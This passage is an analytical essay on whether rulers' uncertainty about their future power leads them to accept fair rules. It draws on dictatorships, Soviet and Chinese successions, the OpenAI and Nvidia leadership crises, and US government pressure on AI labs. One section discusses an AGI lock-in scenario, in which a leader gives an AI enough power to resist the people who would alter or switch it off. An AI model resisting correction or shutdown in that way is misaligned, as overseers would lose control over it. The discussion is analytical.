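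A research assistant who coded 14 of the cases without seeing Treisman's results also attributed 12 of them to mistakes. A larger problem is that he studied only countries that became democratic. A dictator who called a referendum with the same confidence and won does not appear in the data, so the study cannot show how often rulers' confidence is misplaced. Not every mistake comes from overconfidence, either. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose a successor who turned out to want a different system. In an earlier version of the study, Treisman (2017) did link the mistakes to overconfidence and to the illusion of control, people's tendency to believe they can steer events that they cannot.

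Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler of Chile, was certain he would win a plebiscite on his rule. His advisers had watched Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine dictator, disgrace himself with a rigged election in 1986, and they decided that their best defence was to make fraud impossible. Pinochet lost, and only then began years of negotiating protections for the military.

Treisman thinks rulers' poor information is part of the problem. Frightened people tell pollsters and officials what they want to hear, so a leader's support can look solid until it collapses. He expects leaders to learn from experience, but he also expects hubris and filtered information to build up over time, so both newcomers and veterans may be especially prone to error. He suggests that a group of leaders may examine policies better than a single ruler does. By this reasoning, a chief executive whose board has stopped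 questioning him would be a poor judge of his own chances of staying in control.

### Poland's communists and the election of 1989

In early 1989 Poland's ruling communist party negotiated partly free elections with Solidarity, the independent trade union that led the opposition. Solidarity could compete for every seat in a new Senate but only some of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, and both sides expected the party to remain in charge. In June Solidarity won every Sejm seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*. The small parties that had always voted with the communists then began to talk of deserting them, so the communists' majority was no longer guaranteed.

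Kaminski (1999) argues in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* that the party accepted these elections because it overrated its popular support. He says both sides could have accepted the single transferable vote instead, in which voters rank the candidates and seats go roughly in proportion to support. Under majority voting, a party that comes second everywhere wins nothing, so the communists had a strong selfish reason to want proportional rules, but only if they thought they might come second.

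Hayden reached a similar conclusion in *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*, based on the Politburo's records and interviews with the party's leaders, mostly in 1999 and 2000. The negotiators did not think they were giving up power. Most of them saw the deal as a breathing space before fully competitive elections, planned for 1993. They ignored advice from sympathetic experts and repeatedly failed to get up-to-date information about the rules they were accepting. Przeworski expected groups that do not know their relative strength to write rules that protect whoever turns out weaker, but the Polish communists wrongly thought they knew theirs.

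Public Seminar's *The People's Vote That Ended Communism* attributes the general expectation of a mixed result to poor polling and to a reasonable belief that voters would not all rally behind a single opposition group. Solidarity's leaders did not foresee the landslide either. If the forecast was reasonable, the communists were less foolish than Kaminski and Hayden suggest, but they still acted as if they could rely on it. A party that saw even a modest chance of a heavy defeat would have had good reason to ask for proportional rules as insurance.

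Polish politicians did not become much better at predicting which electoral law would help them. *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation* (2002) reports that until 1993 the parties kept trying to maximize their seats by changing the law, and that their efforts were "hardly rewarded". Buchanan expected people facing this kind of uncertainty to settle for rules that are good for everyone, but the Polish parties still sought laws that would favor them.

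Overconfidence can also lead rulers to accept impartial rules that they expect never to need or suffer under. The year before the plebiscite, Pinochet's government signed the United Nations Convention Against Torture, and eleven years later his accusers used it against him. The head of an AI company who felt sure of staying ahead might likewise sign a strict agreement on how the winner must behave, because he expected to interpret it himself. He would have a reason to break it as soon as he found out he was wrong. According to other members of the junta, Pinochet tried something similar on the night he lost the plebiscite, when he demanded a state of emergency and they refused.

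## Splits and purges inside a winning coalition

The officers who refused Pinochet that night were members of his own junta. A group that takes control of a state, or of transformative AI, still has to settle who rules within it. Until it does, each member may lose the next internal dispute, even if the group is safe from outsiders.

### How often insiders remove rulers

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office against their will between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths and constitutional exits such as elections and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

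| How the leader fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every forced removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. These removals are still the most common cause of exit when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year. About two thirds of all the dictators in his data lost power unconstitutionally, and insiders removed a little under half of all the dictators.

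Narrower definitions give smaller numbers. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, the *Archigos* dataset of political leaders has about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them coups. The dissertation also cites a dataset with 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024.

These figures describe dictatorships, whereas the head of an American company or government faces courts, shareholders and elections. The figures are most useful for judging what would happen after a small group had used AI to free itself from such limits. A member of that group would then live under the conditions Svolik studied, and he should think it quite likely that his partners would remove him from power.

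### Which groups can stay together

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked which ruling groups survive when nobody can make a binding promise. In their model, each member has a strength, a number that might stand for troops, money or followers. Any subgroup with more than half the total strength can expel the others, who lose everything. Those who remain share power in proportion to their strength, and can then expel one another in the same way. Each member therefore has to work out, before joining an expulsion, whether he would survive the next one.

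Three members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 are safe from expulsion. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining strength and could expel the weaker. The weaker one would foresee this and refuse to take part. The three form a self-enforcing coalition, a ruling group in which no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and stable afterwards.

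Suppose a fourth member with a strength of 10 joins them. The total is now 22, so an expulsion needs more than 11. He cannot act alone, and nobody will act with him, because he would outweigh any one or two partners (the strongest two have only 9 between them) and expel them next. The three weaker members have 12 together and know that their coalition would be stable without him, so they expel him.

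A little more strength would have saved him:

| Strength of the fourth member | Total | Strength of the other three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 12 | The three expel him |
| 11 | 23 | 12 | The three expel him |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | All four stay |
| 13 | 25 | 12 | He rules alone |

At 12, he and the other three combined each have exactly half, and allying with him is still unsafe for any of them, so nobody moves. At 13, he has more than the other three combined and no longer needs them.

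He could also save himself by becoming weaker. If he gave up strength until he had 4.5, the total would be 16.5. He and the members with 3 and 4 would together have 11.5, enough to expel the member with 5, and those three could then stay together. His two partners would prefer him to the member with 5 because each would have a slightly larger share of the coalition's total strength. This gives a powerful person a selfish reason to accept limits, provided the others can see that he has really given up the strength and cannot take it back.

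Adding allies can make a stable group unstable. When members are nearly equal in strength, a group of three is stable, but if a fourth joins, three of them can expel the other. Groups of five and six are also unstable, while a group of seven is stable. A faction that recruits widely to win may therefore have to shed some members afterwards, and few of them can be sure in advance who will go.

### Four people who cannot measure one another

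In this model, every member knows the others' strength. Suppose instead that the four know only that the fourth member's strength is either 10 or 13, with equal probability. Those who stay in power will share 100 units in proportion to their strength, and anyone they expel will keep 1 unit. If each member values resources by their logarithm, as in Forethought's example, we can calculate the certainty equivalents.

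| Member | Units if the fourth has 10 | Units if the fourth has 13 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 3 | 25 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Strength 4 | 33.3 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Strength 5 | 41.7 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Fourth member | 1 | 100 | 10.0 |

The certainty equivalents total about 27 units, leaving a surplus of about 73. All four members would gain from a rule that forbade expulsions and gave each of them 25 units. If the fourth member turned out to have 10, the members with 4 and 5 would want to drop the rule. If he turned out to have 13, he would want to drop it.

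Strength is hard to measure, partly because it depends on what other people expect. A general's troops may obey him only as long as they think other generals will support him. The members of a ruling group may therefore learn who is strongest only when one of them acts against another. Similarly, the leaders of an AI project might not know whether its engineers, investors or government would back them in a dispute.

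However, uncertainty about strength can also help a leader break a rule. In Svolik's account, a ruler takes office as first among equals, and his allies can restrain him only by threatening to remove him. If they are unsure that a rebellion would succeed, they may tolerate a small seizure of power. Each success makes him stronger and the next rebellion riskier, until no ally can threaten him. Svolik expects this to happen rarely, but he thinks it explains how men like Stalin came to rule alone. Their colleagues could no longer remove them. Stalin died of a stroke, foreign armies overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule.

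### What makes a power-sharing rule hold

No court stands above a dictator and his allies, and a politburo or ruling council cannot fill that gap. But its regular meetings and formal procedures let the members see what the leader is doing, which keeps small misunderstandings from growing into confrontations and makes a real grab for power easier to notice. *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) argues that such bodies help dictatorships survive for this reason, but that they work only when the allies can credibly threaten to punish the leader by rebelling.

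In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, with power and resources that he does not control. A council seat without such power does little to help its holder restrain him. In an AI project, the equivalent would be for different people to control things the leader cannot do without, such as the computing power or the credentials needed to run the most capable model. Sharing power this way is risky for the leader, since anyone who holds such a resource can also use it against him.

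Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) explains why a leader would accept a check on his own power. Before he has won, he needs people to take risks for him, and they know that he will be tempted to cheat them once he is in power. He can recruit more of them if he first sets up a court of supporters who could bring him down for cheating any one of them. He has this motive even if he is sure he will win, as long as he needs help to do it. AI that could do the work of human supporters would therefore weaken the motive.

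The same reasoning can lead a ruling group to hold elections. In the model in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016), elites adopt elections to share power among themselves, without pressure from the population. Such elections might leave most people with little influence over what their rulers do.

### Soviet leaders after Stalin

When Stalin died in March 1953, the men who succeeded him had watched him kill many of their colleagues, and any of them might have been next. A few months earlier he had denounced two of the most senior, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, in front of the party's Central Committee.

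Their first major decision about one another was to remove Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the security police and could have arrested any of the rest. They had army officers seize him in June, and in December a special court sentenced him to death. As in the example with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, men who distrusted one another united against the most dangerous of them. Beria was the last member of the top Soviet leadership whom his colleagues put to death.

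In June 1957 Molotov, Georgy Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich won a majority in the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, to remove Nikita Khrushchev as party leader. Khrushchev insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could decide. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, sent military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, and they supported Khrushchev. By Khrushchev's account, Kaganovich then telephoned and begged him not to treat the losers as Stalin would have. Khrushchev made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia and sent the other two to run a power station in Kazakhstan and a potash works in the Urals.

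Seven years later, in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev and other men Khrushchev had promoted forced him out. They showed him the same mercy, giving him a pension and a house outside Moscow. He reportedly told Mikoyan that nobody could have dreamed of telling Stalin to retire, and he counted the change as his own achievement.

This is close to what a natural veil should produce. Each faction could imagine losing, and each gave up the power to kill defeated rivals. They kept the power to dismiss them, so losers had only a guaranteed minimum, like the one most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's volunteers chose. The rule protected only the people who had made it. In 1958 the Hungarian government, with Soviet approval, hanged Imre Nagy, the prime minister during the 1956 revolt. In 1962 Soviet troops shot more than twenty people dead when strikers marched in Novocherkassk.

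Fear of losing may not have been the only reason. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's terror in 1956, and executing his opponents a year later would have made him look like a hypocrite. The leaders had also brought the security police under the party's control after Beria's arrest, so none of them had the means that Stalin had used. Joseph Torigian argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) that formal votes settled little in the struggles after Stalin and Mao, and that personal prestige, damaging information and control of the army and police mattered more. The events of 1957 support him, since Khrushchev lost the vote in the Presidium and Zhukov helped him reverse it. Soviet leaders never had a dependable rule for choosing who ruled, but their restraint towards losers lasted as long as the Soviet Union did.

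### Chinese leaders after Mao

Deng Xiaoping, who became China's most powerful leader in the years after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, had a personal reason to want limits on a ruler: Mao had purged him twice. In 1980 he criticized the concentration of power in one person and lifelong tenure in office. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Over the next two decades the party developed unwritten norms on retirement ages and on collective decisions by its top leaders.

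China's leaders did not execute the rivals they defeated after Mao's death. The party arrested his widow, Jiang Qing, and her allies a month later, but the court suspended her death sentence and later commuted it. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, kept a seat on the Central Committee for two decades after Deng pushed him aside. Zhao Ziyang, whom Deng removed as party leader in 1989, spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

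The norms did little to restrain Deng himself, who helped force out two party leaders in the 1980s although he never held that post. They did govern how long Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao ruled, who led the party from 1989 to 2012. Svolik attributes the difference to the balance of power. Jiang and Hu each faced a coalition about as strong as his own, while Mao and Deng had no equals who could make them comply.

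Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, is no longer bound by the limits that applied to Jiang and Hu. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the party's top committee, to life in prison for corruption, which ended a common belief that such men were safe from prosecution. In 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit on presidential terms. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022.

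By late 2026 the purges had reached people close to Xi. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended the Central Committee's meeting of 26 to 29 October, down from a total of more than 370 when its term began in 2022. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, which relays reporting by BBC News, puts the number of expulsions at 33, including 16 from the armed forces. Xi's third term has seen 51 removals, compared with 35 in his first and 5 in his second. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has shrunk from seven members to two, Xi and one other.

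Among those expelled was Zhang Youxia, the commission's former vice-chairman. In 2022 Xi had kept him in the leadership at 72, well past the usual retirement age. Zhang benefited from the weakening of that retirement norm, but Xi later turned on him. El País' *Xi Jinping refuerza la disciplina en el Partido Comunista de China* notes that the purges since 2022 have also hit other officials whom Xi promoted. It predicts that Xi will win a fourth term in 2027.

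These officials may have failed to see the danger, or they may have seen it and been unable to stop Xi. Only the first possibility counts against the veil as a motive, because in the second they had the motive but not the strength to act on it. The 2018 vote cannot settle which is true, since a deputy who opposed Xi in public would have put himself at risk. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, quoted by Antena 3, expects the campaign to expand according to how secure Xi feels. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes another common response to internal threats, in which dictators give posts that need competence to people chosen for loyalty.

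Joseph Fewsmith argues in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021) that Chinese politics never became as rule-bound as many observers believed and that personal power decided the important questions throughout. The history of the retirement age supports him. In 1997 the leadership used an age limit of 70 to retire Jiang Zemin's rival Qiao Shi, although Jiang was 71 and stayed. Five years later the limit fell to 68, which forced out another rival, Li Ruihuan. Jiang then gave up the party leadership but remained head of the Central Military Commission until 2004.

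Fewsmith and Svolik agree that a norm could not restrain a leader who had no equals. They disagree about whether the norm had any effect when power was more evenly balanced. China changed its party leader on schedule in 2002 and 2012, and a known timetable probably helped officials notice when somebody overstayed. But each handover also suited the strongest factions of the time, so it is hard to tell how much the norm contributed. If Fewsmith is right, China's leaders never really adopted impartial rules, even with Mao's purges fresh in their memories.

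### The OpenAI board crisis

People have so far lost their jobs, but not their freedom, in quarrels inside AI companies. The clearest case began on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. These directors ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and they owed their duty to its mission. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

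Four of the six directors decided to dismiss Altman. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

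The directors had the legal right to remove Altman and apparently believed this was enough. His power came from the support of the staff and Microsoft, which nobody had measured before that weekend. The employees also had money at stake because the company had been preparing a sale that would let them turn their shares into cash. Boix and Svolik's condition applies here to a board instead of a group of allies, since the directors could vote to punish the chief executive but could not make the punishment last.

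This shows that control of a leading AI company can change hands without warning, and change back within five days. It is less clear whether that made anyone there more willing to accept impartial rules. After a law firm's review in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board and the company announced new governance guidelines, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and a whistleblower hotline. The hotline protects anyone who turns out to need it, but none of these measures made it harder for one person to dominate the company. Altman learned that a board could dismiss him overnight, but also that his staff would probably bring him back. Even if they had not, he would have had a laboratory at Microsoft within three days, a much milder outcome than being sent to a potash works in the Urals.

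### Eleven days at Nvidia

Three years later there was a similar reversal at Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on. Jensen Huang, who had led the company for 33 years, resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November 2026. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that he had apologized four days earlier for being unfaithful to his wife, and that the board was looking into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board said it had no reason to believe that company or national secrets had leaked. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 14 per cent early that day.

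Huang soon offered to come back, but the board turned him down. News.at's *Nvidia-Verwaltungsrat gegen Rückkehr von Ex-Chef Huang* reported that executives across the American technology industry were already calling for his return. Nvidia's employees also overwhelmingly supported him. On Sunday 22 November, President Donald Trump wrote that he hoped the company would reinstate him. The chair had said only days before that the board did not intend to, but on Monday it voted unanimously to do so (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*; Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

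Nvidia's directors said that senior officials had given them confidence that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. That makes the government a participant in the company's internal quarrel, which OpenAI's directors did not have to deal with in public. Huang's position has changed somewhat, however. Nvidia appointed its first board chair, Harvey Jones, when Huang left, and Mint's *‘We will continue to grow’* reports that Jones will stay in the post and that the independent directors will finish their investigation.

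## Succession when a leader dies or leaves

Altman returned to OpenAI within five days, but every leader eventually leaves for good. A ruler who has beaten all his rivals may be able to pick his successor, but he cannot decide what the successor will do after taking over his powers. Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that a succession crisis is the one certainty in any personal dictatorship, and that people act in anticipation of it long before it comes.

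Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had led Kazakhstan since before its independence, resigned as president in 2019 in favour of a loyal colleague, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. He remained chairman of the Security Council, and a special law protected him and his family. After riots in January 2022, Tokayev took over the council. A court later jailed one of Nazarbayev's nephews for embezzlement, and in 2023 parliament repealed the law. Nazarbayev had three decades to build courts that would treat anyone's relatives fairly, but he relied on personal privileges, which lasted less than four years after he stepped down.

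### The heir as a rival

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described a dilemma that rulers face over succession, which he called the crown-prince problem. Once a ruler names an heir, the heir gains allies and resources, and he has a motive to use them in a coup because it would give him more years in power and remove the risk that the ruler will change his mind. But if the ruler names nobody, his supporters cannot count on keeping their positions after his death, so they prepare for a struggle. Some may attempt a coup while he is still alive, since whoever carries out a successful one becomes the obvious person to rally around.

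The economist Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, proposed in 1987 that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, solves most of this problem. Supporters know whom to back, and the son is young enough to wait for his father to die. A brother or a general of the ruler's age may not live long enough to benefit from waiting.

In the model in *Last step to the throne*, however, a fixed order of succession can make conflict between a ruler and his heir more likely, because the ruler cannot switch to a less threatening heir. The ruler becomes less tolerant of his heir as the heir grows stronger, but has less reason to replace him as his own death approaches, so conflict is most likely midway through their relationship.

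### Eight centuries of European monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects the monarch | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
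| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign, in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor, in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Some of this gap could come from other differences between the states. After allowing for parliaments, religion, foreign threats, the age of the state and changes over time, Kokkonen and Sundell estimated that primogeniture cut the risk of deposition by 63 per cent compared with election. When they compared periods within the same state, which removes lasting differences between states, the reduction was 66 per cent. In that comparison, inheritance by brothers made deposition about 2.6 times as likely as election did, so a monarch was apparently safer with no clear heir than with one of his own age.

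Kings may have adopted primogeniture only once they were already secure, and a comparison within states does not fully rule this out. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if it had produced at least one successor who survived his first year, so a king whose new law failed at once was still recorded under the old system. This probably makes primogeniture look somewhat better than it was. The finding that monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to be deposed as those succeeded by sons is weaker evidence still, because people who overthrow a king have good reason to pass over his son.

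A separate study avoids part of this difficulty by looking at monarchs who died naturally, since no rival chose when they died. Using data from 28 states over 800 years, it found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war and that hereditary rules reduced it (quoted in Opalo 2020, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*).

### Do modern dictators gain from succession rules?

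In *Countering Coups*, Frantz and Stein (2017) found that dictators with institutionalized succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that under such rules some ambitious members of the elite have more to gain by waiting than by plotting, which makes them harder for plotters to recruit. Because dictators who are already less at risk of a coup may be more likely to adopt these rules, Frantz and Stein also used instrumental variables to try to isolate the rules' effect.

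A named heir can also protect the ruler directly. *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* calls this the barrier effect, because a challenger has to defeat both the ruler and an heir who wants to preserve the regime he expects to inherit.

Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, doubts that threatened rulers use heirs this way. He trained a statistical model to estimate the probability of a coup in 103 countries, for 2,400 country-years, and found that autocracies at higher risk were less likely to have a vice president. If secure rulers are the ones who appoint heirs, part of the protection that heirs appear to give may be security the rulers already had. Sharman adds that when a ruler names an heir, everyone else learns that they have lost. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe made it clear that his wife would succeed him, which left her rivals with a coup as their only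 way to power.

Mexico's ruling party managed succession by keeping the choice of the next president uncertain. From 1934 to 2000 power passed peacefully eleven times, and each president chose his successor from the cabinet near the end of his six-year term. He kept three or four ministers apparently in contention and told the party his choice as late as possible. Each contender had a selfish reason to defend the rule that presidents leave on time, because he might be next. This is one of the better examples of powerful men being restrained by real uncertainty about their own futures, though it applied only to those who could expect a turn.

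Most other succession rules settle who will rule without changing the ruler's powers. A monarch who feared what would follow him could reduce his uncertainty by fixing the line of descent and still give his subjects no protection. Parliaments did limit monarchs, and when Kokkonen and Sundell compared states, they found that parliaments roughly halved the risk of deposition. But the effect disappeared when they compared periods within the same state, so a selfish king had stronger evidence that succession by his eldest son would make him safer than that a parliament would.

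### Grandchildren as a reason for fairness

Concern for his descendants could give a ruler a motive for impartial rules that extends beyond his own lifetime. Some delegates appealed to this concern at the American Constitutional Convention. George Mason of Virginia used it to argue that the people should elect the House of Representatives. However rich the delegates were, he said, a few years would "distribute their posterity throughout the lowest classes of Society".

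Mason's argument covered only positions he could imagine his family occupying. He attacked the slave trade at the same Convention, but he enslaved more than a hundred people and had no reason to fear that his grandchildren would be slaves.

Vermeule raises a more general objection, that people discount the future. Suppose a rule giving a leader unchecked power is worth 1 unit a year to him for the ten years he expects to stay in office, then costs his family 1 unit a year for the next ninety. Without discounting, he would gain 10 and his family would lose 90. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the gain is worth 7.7 today and the loss 12.1, so he should still reject the rule. Above about 7 per cent, he should accept it. If he cares only half as much about his family's losses as about his own gains, he should accept it even at 5 per cent.

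The Convention gives Vermeule some support. Delegates from large and small states often pursued their short-term interests and settled many of the major questions by bargaining. Vermeule also notes that a decision-maker may know the near future fairly well and the distant future hardly at all, which makes it reasonable to ignore the distant part. A leader who cares only about his own rule places no value on what happens after it, so his descendants give him no reason to compromise.

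Even a ruler devoted to his children may prefer to leave them money, foreign passports or the office itself rather than fair rules. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, a study of 258 non-monarchical rulers since the Second World War, found that elites accepted a ruler's son when they had no experience of choosing a leader through a party. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually did too. A ruler's concern for his family is therefore more likely to lead to fair rules where the family cannot inherit power.

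### After the founders of AI companies

Founders can keep control of a company long after they stop running it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, but their special shares still give them just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about three fifths of the votes at Meta with roughly a seventh of its shares. When the company, then called Facebook, went public in 2012, it told investors that his shares would go to whomever he chose when he died.

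In 2016 Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his wealth and still control the company. A committee of directors negotiated a condition that his extra votes would lapse if he left the leadership. He was willing to give up the chance to pass control to his family in order to keep it longer himself. This fits Vermeule's point about discounting, although Zuckerberg may never have wanted to pass on control, since he planned to give away most of his fortune. Facebook dropped the plan, including the condition, in 2017, shortly before a shareholder lawsuit came to trial.

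The stock exchange a company lists on can determine what happens to its founder's control when he dies or leaves. The Chinese developer MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with extra votes for its founder. The exchange's rules end those votes when the holder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares. American exchanges have no equivalent rule, so a founder who lists there can keep extra votes on whatever terms the company's charter allows. MiniMax's founder knows that strangers will eventually choose who controls his company, so he has more reason than a founder listed in America to care what limits that person will face.

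OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have given separate bodies the power to appoint directors. Since October 2025 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, has the right to appoint a majority of its board. Selling shares to the public would not by itself end either arrangement, but a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and a listing would change who could form that majority. Neither company's chief executive can choose his own successor, so both should be less sure than Zuckerberg of what will follow them.

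The crown-prince problem also exists in companies. A board can dismiss a chief executive more easily when a respected deputy is ready to take over, so a chief executive who wants to stay has a selfish reason not to groom a replacement. OpenAI's directors had no such deputy when they dismissed Altman. Vermeule's discussion of presidential succession suggests a remedy: set the procedure before there is a vacancy. Once a president has died, members of Congress know which candidates a new law would help, and an AI company's directors will know the same about a new rule once its founder falls ill.

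### A machine that carries out a dead leader's wishes

All of this assumes that a leader's successor will be a person with aims of his own. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and the replacements want different things or read the founding documents differently. An AI system's aims are data, which people could copy exactly, store in many places and correct if errors appeared. In cases the founder had not foreseen, the institution could consult a stored system that reasoned as he had. The argument assumes that developers will have learned to make AI pursue the aims they intend, and that the institution will be strong enough to defend itself against everybody else.

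For a ruler, such a system would be a better successor than an eldest son. His supporters would know what to expect, and the system would have no ambition to take over early. He could also stop worrying about how a successor might treat his family or his plans, and without that worry he would have less reason to accept limits on his power. Fifty years of such a system would be enough for most leaders, so the problem remains even if we doubt that it could last for millions.

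One reply is that living people would still control the machines. When the leader died, whoever held the passwords and the data centres would be in Tokayev's position, free to alter the system or switch it off. To prevent that, the leader would have to give the AI enough power to resist them, and then it might also be able to resist him. Unless he was certain of its loyalty, he would face the crown-prince problem again, with the AI as a more capable crown prince. He could test copies of the system in simulations of his death, but he could not observe what it did after he actually died.

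The leader's allies would also have reason to object. Many would be younger than him and would expect to live under the system for decades, with no hope of a turn in charge and nobody to bargain with. Because they don't know how the system would treat them, they have a motive to demand limits while he still needs their help.

No leader has such a system today, so leaders are still uncertain about their successors. But a founder in his forties may expect one within his lifetime, and if he does, he can reasonably put off any promise about what happens to his powers after he is gone.

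## Government takeover as a risk to private AI developers

Even a founder who has chosen a successor can lose control of his company during his lifetime, because a government can take it over. In a nationalization, the state becomes the owner. In a soft nationalization, the company stays privately owned, but the state controls it through access rights, contracts, release conditions or minority stakes. The founder can keep all his shares while officials decide when he may release a model and what customers may do with it.

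### From reporting duties to seizure

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is likely to tighten its control in stages. The government would first find out what the companies are building, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring the companies into classified work and direct some of their computing power. It would consider seizure only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. By December 2026 the government had tried several forms of control short of seizure, though not in that order.

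| Form of control | Legal basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Defense Production Act | A 2023 order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters |
| Access before release | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Since June 2026 the government has asked for 30 days with advanced models before launch |
| Terms of use | Military procurement | Since January 2026 Pentagon contracts for AI must permit "any lawful use" |
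| Exclusion from contracts | Two supply-chain laws | The Pentagon's action against Anthropic in March 2026 |
| Limits on a release | Unclear | Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 |
| Shares or a veto | Negotiated deals | About 10% of Intel, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel |
| Seizure | Probably a new law | No AI company so far |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without relying on the Act, and he held them for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. These rules make a lasting seizure difficult, but eight weeks would be a long time for an AI company to lose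 control.

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington further toward control of private AI: a model with recognizably dangerous abilities, an advance that officials learn about too late, a military that has come to depend on private models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A company's success makes the first and third more likely. A better model may protect its owner from rivals, but it also gives the state more reason to want it, so staying ahead does not by itself remove the owner's uncertainty about keeping control.

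### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

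The fullest account of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin based on emails, sworn statements and the government's own files. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and everyone connected with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger in the first case and as essential to national security in the second.

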